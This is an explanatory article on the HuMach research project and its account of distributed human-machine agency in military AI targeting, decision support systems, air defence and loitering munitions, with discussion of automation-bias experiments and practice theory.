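# The HuMach project on how humans and machines share agency in military AI

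## The HuMach project and the debate over human control

HuMach is a research project at the University of Southern Denmark that studies what happens to human agency, a person's capacity to make choices and act on them, when armed forces use artificial intelligence to help make decisions. Its full name is "Human-Machine Interaction: The Distributed Agency of Humans and Machines in Military AI". The researchers' main claim is that when a military uses AI to find, choose or assess targets, the decision arises from the interaction of people and machines, and nobody can attribute it to either alone. They call this distributed agency. If they are right, a rule based only on whether a person approved the attack misses much of how the decision came about.

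Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations who directs the university's Center for War Studies, leads the project. A Sapere Aude grant of DKK 5.8 million from the Independent Research Fund Denmark, which gives these grants to younger researchers to build their own groups, funds the work (Jørgensen, 2023, *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode*). Bode was one of 39 recipients that year. The project page, *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (Center for War Studies, 2024), gives the dates as 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028. The centre's staff pages, *Ingvild Bode* and *Anna Nadibaidze*, list a start date one year later, but the earlier date is probably right because Lund University (2025) announced a talk in March 2025 by Nadibaidze, already a HuMach researcher.

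Nadibaidze, a postdoctoral researcher, works on Responsible AI, the agenda under which states promise to use military AI lawfully, accountably and under human oversight. Four people from outside the university collaborate with the team: Denise Garcia of Northeastern University, Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University, Anisa Heritage of the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Chandler and Heritage take part in a personal capacity.

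The project has three stated aims: to work out what distributed agency in warfare is, to study how working with machines affects people's deliberative space, and to identify what governance this requires. Bode explained deliberative space to Jørgensen as the extent to which soldiers can critically assess or question an AI system's output. An analyst who sees a building flagged on a screen has such space if she can open the source images, ask a colleague and reject the suggestion, but very little if she sees only a score and has forty more flagged buildings waiting.

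HuMach overlaps with two other projects that Bode led with European Research Council money. AutoNorms (August 2020 to July 2025) studied how military AI changes norms, the shared understandings of what is appropriate. CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies* records that AutoPractices grew out of AutoNorms' finding that a reduced form of human control was coming to be seen as normal. AutoPractices, which SIPRI (2025) dated from June 2024 to December 2025, produced a toolkit of best practices. HuMach is meant to answer the more basic question of how human agency changes when people share tasks with machines.

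### The targeting cycle and the system lifecycle

An air strike, such as one on an enemy fuel depot, involves a series of decisions, though from outside it looks like one. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) places the strike in the fifth of six phases of the targeting cycle, the sequence by which a military sets objectives, finds and selects targets, approves and carries out attacks, and assesses the results.

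1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance. The commander of the joint force turns political and strategic direction into objectives. Staff then pick out the "target sets", broad classes of target approved by NATO's governing council, that would serve them. Fuel supply might be one. The output is the targeting annex to the operation plan.
2. Target development. Intelligence staff study how the adversary's fuel system works and narrow it down to a particular depot. A validation board, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, checks the depot against the commander's objectives and the law. It may go on the joint target list, on a restricted list if there are limits on when or how forces may strike it, or on the no-strike list.
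3. Capabilities analysis. Staff work out which lawful action would have the desired effect, choose suitable weapons and estimate the unintended harm. They produce a draft list of targets in order of priority.
4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment. The commander gives final approval. The approved list is a formal order to the subordinate commands to engage the targets on it.
5. Mission planning and force execution. The subordinate commands plan the mission and issue their own orders, such as an air tasking order, and headquarters monitors the attack.
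6. Assessment. Staff judge the physical damage, whether the depot still functions and what its loss did to the fuel system as a whole. They track civilian casualties, and recommend either striking again or taking the depot off the list. The recommendations feed the next turn of the cycle.

People exercise judgement in every phase. NATO requires formal records of decisions and advice, above all in phases 2 (validation) and 4 (approval), both of which come before anyone releases a weapon. Much of the work is also done before that point. According to one estimate in a 2018 article by Merel Ekelhof, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The people who carry out an attack must still call it off if the target turns out not to be military, or if they expect excessive harm to civilians.

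The time targeting takes varies widely. In deliberate targeting, forces engage known and validated targets, either on a schedule or on call. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff did not detect, locate or select in time for deliberate targeting, and it normally happens within the current 24-hour period. Staff still have to develop, validate and prioritise a wholly unexpected target, but they must do it faster. Deliberative space is probably smallest in these cases.

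Doctrine describes how staffs should work, and the allies do not agree on all of it. The United States alone recorded ten reservations. In one, it rejects the presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action.

The system lifecycle is easy to confuse with the targeting cycle because both have a stage of "validation". The targeting cycle describes an operation, while the system lifecycle follows a piece of technology from research and design through procurement, testing and use to review and retirement. Validating a target means checking that forces are allowed to attack it, whereas validating a system means checking that the software does what its users need. Once in use, a program may serve in many targeting cycles, and in several phases of each.

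The HuMach project and the debate over human control both concern the choices of people who never see an operation. For example, an engineer might train an image-recognition program mostly on pictures of desert terrain. Years later, that choice could affect whether the program correctly flags a fuel depot or mistakes a dairy for one, even though she had no part in the targeting. For this reason, Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, told a UN meeting in Geneva that one cannot think about deployment and use in isolation from the earlier stages.

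### What decision support systems do

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to organise data, make predictions or recommend actions to a human decision-maker. Militaries used computers in this role for decades before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), an AutoNorms report, gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A person wrote the formula, and the same input always gives the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to understand how they get from input to output.

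Militaries are drawn to AI mostly because they have so much information to process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that commanders at the operational level of war must take in a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. The United States had more than four million hours of drone video by 2019. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017, applied image recognition to such footage, which analysts had previously reviewed by hand. Some armed forces that struggle to recruit also see AI as a possible remedy, and Bode (2025) mentions Japan and Britain as examples in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*.

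Researchers commonly sort the uses into three types. In descriptive use, the software collects and presents what sensors and files already contain, such as by putting drone images, satellite pictures and intercepted messages on a single map. In predictive use, the software estimates something that nobody has observed. For example, Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly took call and location data from Pakistan's mobile network and scored people by how closely their habits resembled a terrorist courier's. In prescriptive use, the software recommends a course of action, such as which weapon to use against a building given its location and the expected civilian damage.

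One system can do all of these things, so the three words describe uses better than they describe products. The uses differ in what they leave for the person to do. A map appears to leave the conclusion open, whereas a recommendation supplies one, and AutoNorms warns in its *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* to the United Nations that such systems restrict a decision-maker's options. Even a map is not neutral, because, as Bode points out, the data behind these systems typically lack the context needed to understand how people behave.

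### Meaningful human control and the loop

In the fuel depot example, all three kinds of software could have finished their work before phase 5 began. The international debate about military AI, by contrast, started with weapons that might one day fire on their own.

The phrase "meaningful human control", which came to dominate the debate, originated in the campaign group Article 36's response to British policy. In 2013 the British government told parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal provided the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 pointed out the contradiction and argued that a promise of "human control" was not enough, because a human always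 sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

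*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control", but notes that "human control" had already appeared in a 2010 statement by arms control experts and a 2012 US directive. Many states welcomed the idea at a UN expert meeting in May 2014. By then, UNIDIR found, people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", and it was no longer clear what humans were supposed to control. Some took the term to mean that an operator makes every critical decision. Others thought that good design and reliable behaviour could be enough, without anyone approving each attack.

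A simpler scheme, used alongside this, sorts weapons by a person's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. With a human on the loop, the system detects targets and fires on them by itself, and the person can only veto, often within a short time. With the human off the loop, a person has no part in the decision once the system is active, which is what most people mean by an autonomous weapon. The scheme has lasted because it is easy to write a policy that requires a human in the loop, or at least on it.

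Classifying systems by where the human is in relation to the loop works badly for decision-support software. The software doesn't attack anything itself and a person formally makes every decision, so almost any such system counts as having a human in the loop. That includes both a program that puts drone footage on a map and one that produces ranked lists of people to strike, faster than anyone can check them. The classification leaves out what the human is able to do in that position. At the UN in June 2026, Bode made the same point about operators who have the final say over targets, and used the term "nominal human control" for situations in which people appear to be in control but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to exercise it.

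Bode holds that the early debate was chiefly concerned with the last stage of targeting, when a weapon is used. This seems true of the diplomacy, which took place in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, but less true of the founding text, in which Article 36 already asked that planners, as well as operators, know why a specific object had been suggested as a target. Nearly the same question applies to decision support systems today. In 2014, UNIDIR asked whether meaningful control was equally necessary at each step, including intelligence collection. The wider question was therefore raised early, but for about a decade most of the attention went elsewhere.

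The loop scheme is still useful for separating weapons that need human approval from those that do not. Bode cites reports from Ukraine of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, striking without human approval in the last stage of flight. When a weapon does need approval, the person responsible can refuse it. How often people in that position use their judgement is an empirical question that neither the label "in the loop" nor the criticism of it can answer.

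In April 2024, after HuMach had received its grant but four months before the project began, Bode and Nadibaidze published an essay on this problem, *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, on the international law blog Opinio Juris. They state in a closing note that the essay outlines the "initial thinking that forms the basis" of HuMach. They first observe that military personnel are generally working with AI rather than being replaced by it. Personnel use it daily, in targeting and elsewhere, and share tasks with it that once relied on human thought. Bode and Nadibaidze argue that this may change the quality of human agency itself, and they prefer the term "agency" to "control", the term used in the earlier debate.

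Their evidence at this point was general and came from human-factors research, the study of how people cope with complex machines. That field has long documented poor understanding of what a system is doing, heavy workload and biased decisions. They offered no study of a military unit at work and called their examination preliminary. They left the new project to examine what forms distributed agency takes in armed forces.

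## What distributed agency means

### From control to agency

Bode objects to the word "control" because it suggests that influence runs only from the person to the machine. In a short essay in Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues' collection *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), she argues that AI also influences people, because sharing cognitive tasks with it can change what they are able to decide. Asking about a person's agency covers this effect, which is missed by asking only how well the person controls a system.

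"Control" and "agency" are closer in meaning than they may seem. Article 36 wanted operators to know so much that someone could make most of Bode's criticisms while still using the word "control". Using "agency" instead mainly leads researchers to look first at the person's own judgement.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 outside experts helped write, defines agency by three checkable conditions. A person must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. A soldier who has a working veto but doesn't know how the software scores targets meets only the third condition.

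Some military specialists also dislike the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the word implies machines with little autonomy and a human who micromanages them. They would rather have people command machines much as officers command subordinates, by setting intent and limits and leaving the method open. They worry that control will hold the machines back, whereas Bode worries that people will have less choice than the word suggests.

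Armed forces usually call the relationship human-machine teaming, and the idea is to give each side the tasks it does best. A British Ministry of Defence note of 2018 makes this the principle for deciding what to automate. Engineers have used lists of what each side does better since at least the 1970s, under the name MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Bode takes up a criticism by the automation researchers Dekker and Woods that these lists treat strengths and weaknesses as fixed. Moving a task to a machine gives the person a different job, with new ways to fail. If software analyzes the drone footage, the analyst has to monitor the software, and people are bad at staying alert for rare errors.

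*Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a team's agency as the sum of human and artificial intelligence. That agency cannot be a simple sum on Bode's account, because the human part changes when the machine joins.

### The argument

Bode's argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Military personnel increasingly make decisions with AI, which does not simply replace them.
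2. Sharing cognitive tasks with AI shapes what people notice, what they consider and what they have time to question.
3. Agency lies in the relations between people and machines, and in the practices they perform, and not in either of them separately.

Therefore agency in these decisions is distributed, and inspecting the final approval is not enough to understand how a decision came about.

The premise that people decide with AI is a factual claim that could stop being true. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that agentic AI, systems that take actions on their own to reach a goal, could reduce the human role to giving final approval. That would still be a decision made with AI, though the person would contribute little to it. If the approval step were also removed, the human contribution would come entirely from those who designed, bought and deployed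 the system.

The idea of distributed agency depends mainly on the claim that sharing tasks with machines shapes people's choices. Bode notes that an analyst can search more data than any staff could read, but that the results lack context. Hepworth and colleagues, discussing software that only displays a common picture of the battlefield, observe that every piece of information may influence a decision. This is a difficulty for the claim, because if it requires only influence, paper maps also distribute agency.

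In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes software that presents one "best" target and filters out the alternatives before the commander looks, so the commander never gets to weigh them. A human staff officer filters too, but the commander can ask her what she left out and why, and she cannot get through thousands of buildings in an hour.

US policy has so far done little to address this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support. They attribute this gap to a presumption that decision support systems preserve human judgement because they shape the use of force without carrying it out.

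The premise about relations comes from science and technology studies. Actor-network theory, an approach from that field, traces how people and things together bring about an outcome, and calls each participant an "actant". If a program hides every building that scores below 70, for example, that threshold is an actant because it affects what the unit attacks. Bode also draws on the theorist Karen Barad's idea that agency exists in the relations between people and objects and in what they do, rather than being something each of them has. This starting point is contested. Engen (2016), in *Machine Agency and its Implications on Trust*, noted that most models in psychology and sociology attribute agency only to humans.

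### How deliberative space shrinks

Bode calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over one's own critical thinking, one of the best-documented threats to people's judgement. People may act on wrong advice or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. She writes that they often defer to systems more or less uncritically, and more so under stress. Recent experiments with military participants support this less than one might expect.

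*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received advice and could change their answer. The advice was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and was randomly right or wrong. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a nine-country survey.

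In the easier rounds, where participants could check the features themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and background in AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, a pattern the researchers call algorithm aversion.

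That 45 per cent is probably too high. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 520 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The low rate of automation bias is more reliable, but it may not carry over to targeting. The cadets answered before they saw the AI's answer, whereas someone who reviews nominated targets sees the machine's answer first. They also had no queue of further cases, and no lives depended on the result. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. An army's formal approval of a system might have the same effect.

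*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to the real task by building a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and running two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when collateral damage would be high, and no sign of the feared automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what seems to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that this difference disappeared when participants received more detail.

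This counts against the idea that soldiers generally defer to AI. It is compatible with the broader claim that AI changes people's choices, since approval depended on whether the information came from software or from people. But if both deference and distrust confirm that claim, the claim doesn't predict much. HuMach would have to specify when to expect deference and when to expect distrust.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts working in their own field. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected the AI's errors less often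 when doing so took extra work. Talbert imagines a targeting screen where questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but participants relied more on the AI and the errors seemed to become more severe.

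Time pressure in targeting also comes from the number of targets to review. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The system would match the year's work in two days, and the army would then need many more reviewers or much quicker reviews. He considers the speed and scale of target production a deeper risk than automation bias, though he says this view rests on theory, not data. Bode similarly argues that when militaries aim to fight at "machine speed", the time a person spends thinking becomes a delay to be removed.

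Loss of skill happens more slowly. In her notes for the *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the UN meeting in June, Bode warns that people who hand complex tasks to AI may lose the ability to do them. The Australian Army Research Centre discusses a related worry of the philosopher Shannon Vallor, "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software get worse at making them. However, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how handing tasks over would ideally free people for larger questions, such as whether an operation complies with the law.

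Talbert recounts a training exercise that shows why the old skills still matter. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, head lowered. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's uneven walk. An analyst who had stopped working with raw footage might have missed it. We cannot tell from this one anecdote how quickly such skills fade.

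### A hypothetical example: 120 targets in an hour

Suppose a headquarters wants to cut off an enemy's fuel supply. Software compares 3,000 buildings with known fuel sites and nominates 120 as targets, and three reviewers have one hour to validate them. That gives them 180 minutes of reviewing time in total, or 90 seconds per target.

Even this assumes only one person looks at each target and nobody takes a break. If two people had to check every target independently, each check could last 45 seconds. If a reviewer with 40 targets spent ten minutes on each of three doubtful ones, she would have about 49 seconds for each of the other 37.

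Before the hour began, other people had made choices that limit what the reviewers can do:

| When | Who chose what | What a reviewer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Years earlier, in development | Engineers chose the images from which the software learned what a fuel site looks like | Very little, and she may not know which images they used |
| Setting objectives | The commander chose fuel supply as the thing to attack | Nothing within the hour |
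| Developing targets | Intelligence staff chose the data sources and the score a building needs to make the list | Reject any of the 120, but not see the other 2,880 |
| Setting up the screen | A designer chose to show a score, one image and an "approve" button | Look for the source images, if she has time |
| Planning the review | A senior officer assigned three people and one hour | Ask for more time |

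The effects continue after the review. Planners match weapons to the targets left on the list, and the commander sees targets that reviewers have already validated. The people who carry out the attack can still call it off, but they may see even less of the evidence. Afterwards, staff assess the buildings that their forces struck, so a fuel site that the software missed may never be found. If the unit also feeds the reviewers' approvals back into the software as confirmed examples, hurried decisions will shape the next list.

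In AutoPractices' terms, the reviewers can act because they can reject a target. Whether they can also understand the system and deliberate depends on the choices in the table. An investigator who asked only whether a person had approved each strike would find that someone had.

However, people made every choice in the table. With 30 reviewers, each target would have had 15 minutes of review. Talbert therefore calls the problem institutional. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior levels of the organisation are at fault. It is fair to ask how much, if any, of what happened in that hour was the machine's agency.

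### The spectrum from human to machine agency

In the January 2025 policy brief, Bode draws a line with human agency at one end, machine agency at the other and distributed agency between them. Five points on the line, P1 to P5, stand for practices of human-machine interaction, some of which leave more room for human judgement than others. The line has no units, and the positions of the points are illustrative rather than measured.

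Because each point stands for a practice, the same software could appear in several places. The 90-second review would be towards the machine end. If the reviewers had a day and picked their own candidates before opening the software's list, the review would be nearer the human end. Bode suggests following practices over time to see which way they move.

Doing so would require measuring something such as the minutes spent on each target or how often reviewers open the source images. The share of nominations they reject would be a poor measure on its own, since a low share could mean either that reviewers defer to the software or that the software is good. A real operation would also need many points because, as Bode notes, many people and systems interact in it at once.

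### Objections and replies

The claim that agency lies in relations may treat people and machines as too alike. A reviewer has intentions, can give reasons and can refuse an order. A score threshold can do none of these things, yet both are actants. In the brief, Bode does distinguish between people and AI, associating people with common sense and judgement in context, and AI with a lack of understanding of the world and an inability to say "I don't know". Bode and Nadibaidze add that any "AI agency" results from the activity of programmers, data labellers and the people whose data was used in training, which has become invisible by the time anyone uses the system. Lucy Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) takes a comparable approach, examining how people and machines come to be treated as similar or different in practice.

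This reply makes the theory more plausible but weakens its main claim. If the machine's contribution consists of earlier human choices, agency is spread across many people at different times, and it is less obvious why it can't be assigned to people alone. Bode could answer that machine learning produces patterns that no programmer chose. That seems a better basis for the main claim than actor-network theory, which applies equally to paper maps.

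HuMach's practical conclusion may not depend on its relational premise. If AI affects which options people see when they make a decision, and how long they have to question them, a record of the final approval leaves out much of what produced the decision. Someone who believes that only humans have agency can accept this, so governments can accept the practical conclusion without the theory. The relational premise mostly adds advice on method, which is to study what a unit does with its software instead of studying the operator and the product separately. *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper, likewise presents agency "jointly constituted" by humans and AI as an analytical concept, which researchers can find useful without settling what agency is.

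Another problem with the spectrum is that any move towards machine agency on a single line is a move away from human agency. But Bode and Nadibaidze wrote in 2024 that they did not expect "zero-sum outcomes". A search tool that finds the original images in seconds increases the machine's share of the work and also lets the analyst question more. An understaffed unit without any software may still have little chance to deliberate. Two scales, one for what the machine contributes and one for what the person can understand, consider and do, would show both cases.

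Bode's texts support a partial reply, since she says that AI gives people new possibilities as well as constraints. The line could be read as showing each side's share of a decision, while the total amount of agency grows or shrinks. But then a falling human share would not always be a loss. To support her warnings about the balance tilting towards machines, Bode would also need to show what people can no longer do.

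In June 2026, Bode defined human agency as the "intentional capacity" to take actions and affect outcomes. If all agency requires intention, software presumably has none, and the machine end of the spectrum is empty. If machine agency doesn't require intention, it is a different kind of thing from human agency, and it is unclear what a point halfway between them means.

But she was defining only human agency. In the same notes she described a "two-sided relationship" between people and AI systems, which requires only that each affect the other. The AutoPractices toolkit similarly refers to preventing "undue AI influence". "Machine agency" in the 2025 brief could therefore mean how far a system's output determines what people do. The spectrum would then run from practices in which people's own judgement mostly decides the outcome to practices in which the system's output mostly does, without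 implying that the software intends anything.

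## Practice theory and the case studies

HuMach's researchers study how people and machines share agency by looking at what people routinely do with AI, an approach they take from practice theory. A practice is a patterned way of doing something in a social setting, such as how diplomats draft a resolution or how a missile crew checks a radar track before firing. Practice theorists in International Relations hold that international politics consists largely of such routines, and that official declarations are only one part of it. To learn how much control an army keeps over its weapons, they would study its training, its screens and its crews' habits as well as its policy papers.

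Most research on international norms has started from public debate. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (2024), Bode and her colleague Hendrik Huelss write that early scholars treated a norm's adoption into law as both the goal and the end of its development. Later scholars showed that states keep altering a norm's meaning as they apply it and argue over it, but these scholars still mostly studied what states do in public. Bode and Huelss want to study what happens out of sight as well, when engineers design a system, instructors train people for it and crews operate it. For example, armies had used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since the Second World War, but public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and the treaty banning them came in 1997. Bode and Huelss argue that armies were already making norms about mines during those decades,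 just by using them.

The Center for War Studies describes practices as a "sensitising concept" in HuMach, meaning an idea that helps researchers decide where to look without predicting what they will find. For example, it might lead them to study how reviewers check targets. That guidance can be unhelpful but not false, unlike a hypothesis such as "reviewers who have less than two minutes per target reject fewer targets." A sensitising concept suits a project that is still working out what distributed agency is, but HuMach's findings can't count against it, so any claim that could be wrong has to come from elsewhere. The most important such claim is Bode's account of how practices make norms.

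### How practices make norms

In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (European Journal of International Relations, 2023), Bode argues that the use of existing weapons shaped a norm about human control while diplomats were still discussing whether to write one down.

1. Engineers design a weapon to react faster than a person can, and leave the person a smaller task. In the French Crotale air defence system, for instance, software detects and tracks the targets, and the operator has a limited time in which to override its choice of sensor.
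2. Armed forces train operators for the smaller task.
3. Crews repeat it, and more states buy similar systems, until this is the usual way of doing the job.
4. People come to see the usual way as an appropriate way.
5. When states discuss human control at the UN, they start from a role that has already shrunk, and few of them question it.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) describes the norm as the unplanned result of various states designing and using such systems over decades.

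The fourth step depends on a distinction between normality, which is what people typically do, and normativity, which is what they think they ought to do. Bode and Huelss argue that states can come to see what they typically do as right, whereas scholars usually assume that states first agree on what is right and then behave accordingly. Bode and Huelss borrow from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who separated norms that the law lays down from norms that people derive from an average.

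Some military software derives norms from averages. Skynet, the American program that scored Pakistani phone users, looked for unusual patterns of movement. It reportedly identified Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a member of a terrorist organisation, apparently because his reporting trips made his travel look abnormal. Designers make similar choices when they write a target profile, the pattern of heat, radar or other sensor data that a weapon will treat as a target. A broader profile misses fewer real targets but also matches more things that are not targets. When designers choose how broad to make it, they decide how many mistakes are acceptable, probably without discussion outside the programme.

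The step from normal to appropriate is the hardest to establish. People routinely do things they don't approve of, and a crew may accept a six-second decision as a regrettable necessity. Bode and Huelss say that the relationship between the two needs further, detailed study. To show that a norm exists, a researcher needs evidence that people both follow the practice and find it acceptable.

Bode looks for some of this evidence in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. She finds that participants ignored the reduced human role, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it positively, but did not scrutinise it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on such weapons, seems to provide an example. It wrote in 2020 that air defence systems such as Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". If even these campaigners accept the systems,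 the practice looks widely acceptable. But the campaign also gave its reasons, which were that the systems operate within tight limits, aim at munitions and allow a person to override them. That reads more like a judgement than a habit, and Bode would have to show that the reasons came after the habit.

Calling such a norm bad also raises a problem. *The purpose of United Nations Security Council practice* points out that Vincent Pouliot, a leading practice theorist, does not aim to contribute to normative theory. Bode, by contrast, regards the reduced human role as a danger. But if practices determine what counts as appropriate, she needs a standard from outside those practices to say that they have gone wrong. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), she and Huelss contrasted "procedural norms", which emerge as people develop and use weapons,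 with fundamental norms, which the procedural ones often contradict. Fundamental norms could supply the standard, but then practice theory alone does not support her warnings.

### Air defence systems

The evidence for this account comes from AutoNorms rather than HuMach. AutoNorms' European grant helped pay for studies of air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision support systems. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust also supported the first two studies.

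In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, the last defence of a ship or base; 11 protect a wider area; and six intercept ballistic missiles. Because they could not judge the quality of human control from product descriptions, they used two proxies: how quickly a system in automatic mode can go from detecting a target to engaging it, and how many targets it can handle at once. For five of the close-in systems, the reported time was about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

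Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods, and then have to understand a complicated situation within seconds. Six seconds is the least time an operator might have, and operators may usually have longer. The crew also has to switch the system to automatic mode first, and its rules of engagement, which are often secret, may not allow that.

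The second part of the study covers five failures. Air defence crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Tehran in 2020, and American Patriot batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In the 1988 case, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter heading towards the ship. All 290 people on board the airliner died. Bode and Watts argue that operators have been "set up to fail" by roles that nobody could perform well, whereas investigators and commentators often attribute such failures to human error.

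The background to the 1988 case complicates this explanation. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had observed the jet for an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement, which made it easier for the captain of the Vincennes to fire. Having more time had not prevented the attack on the Stark, and people, rather than the Vincennes's software, gave the order to act aggressively against perceived threats.

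In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, a review published by Air University Press, the US Navy commander Jason Highley criticises the use of five such failures in a 2022 book by Bode and Huelss. He objects that human failure was a root cause of all five, and that Bode and Huelss ignore the far more numerous successes. He adds that the Aegis system, which the Vincennes carried, does only what people have prescribed, and that crews can leave automatic mode at any time.

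Highley is right that five failures can't show how often human control breaks down. For that, researchers would also need the cases in which an operator stopped a mistaken engagement, and armed forces have little reason to publish them. His point about human error is less damaging, because a badly designed role can cause a person to err. He also argues that if control had been slipping, public debate would have had ample opportunity over the years to reveal it. Bode would say that an unspoken norm works precisely through a lack of debate, so the lack of debate is consistent with both views.

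A British parliamentary answer from 2014, which Bode and Watts quote, suggests the norm could be narrower than they think. The government said a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. It said humans also acquire the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A government that sees air defence as an exception may accept a small human role against incoming missiles and still reject such a small role elsewhere.

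### Loitering munitions

Loitering munitions are a better test of whether the reduced role has spread, because they attack vehicles and people and can move over a wide area. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models from companies in ten states, including eight Israeli and four American models. At least 16 states had acquired them. The catalogue includes some models that never entered service but leaves out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because analysts disagree on whether it is a loitering munition. Bode and Watts also examined how forces used such weapons in Libya, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and in Ukraine.

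Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having a human in the loop who can call off the strike if conditions change. Many also hint that the weapon could attack without that person. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts suggested that forces in Libya may have used the Turkish Kargu-2 to attack militias without immediate human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that the operator fully performs every mission. Before the UN report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

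The anti-personnel munitions that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A munition with the longest range could in principle strike anywhere within about 7,850 square kilometres, compared with about 80 for one with the shortest. The operator's difficulty is different from the one in air defence, because the operator may not know at launch what the target will be, and civilians may have moved into the area by the time the munition finds one. Bode and Watts therefore expect greater uncertainty about when, where and against whom armed forces use violence.

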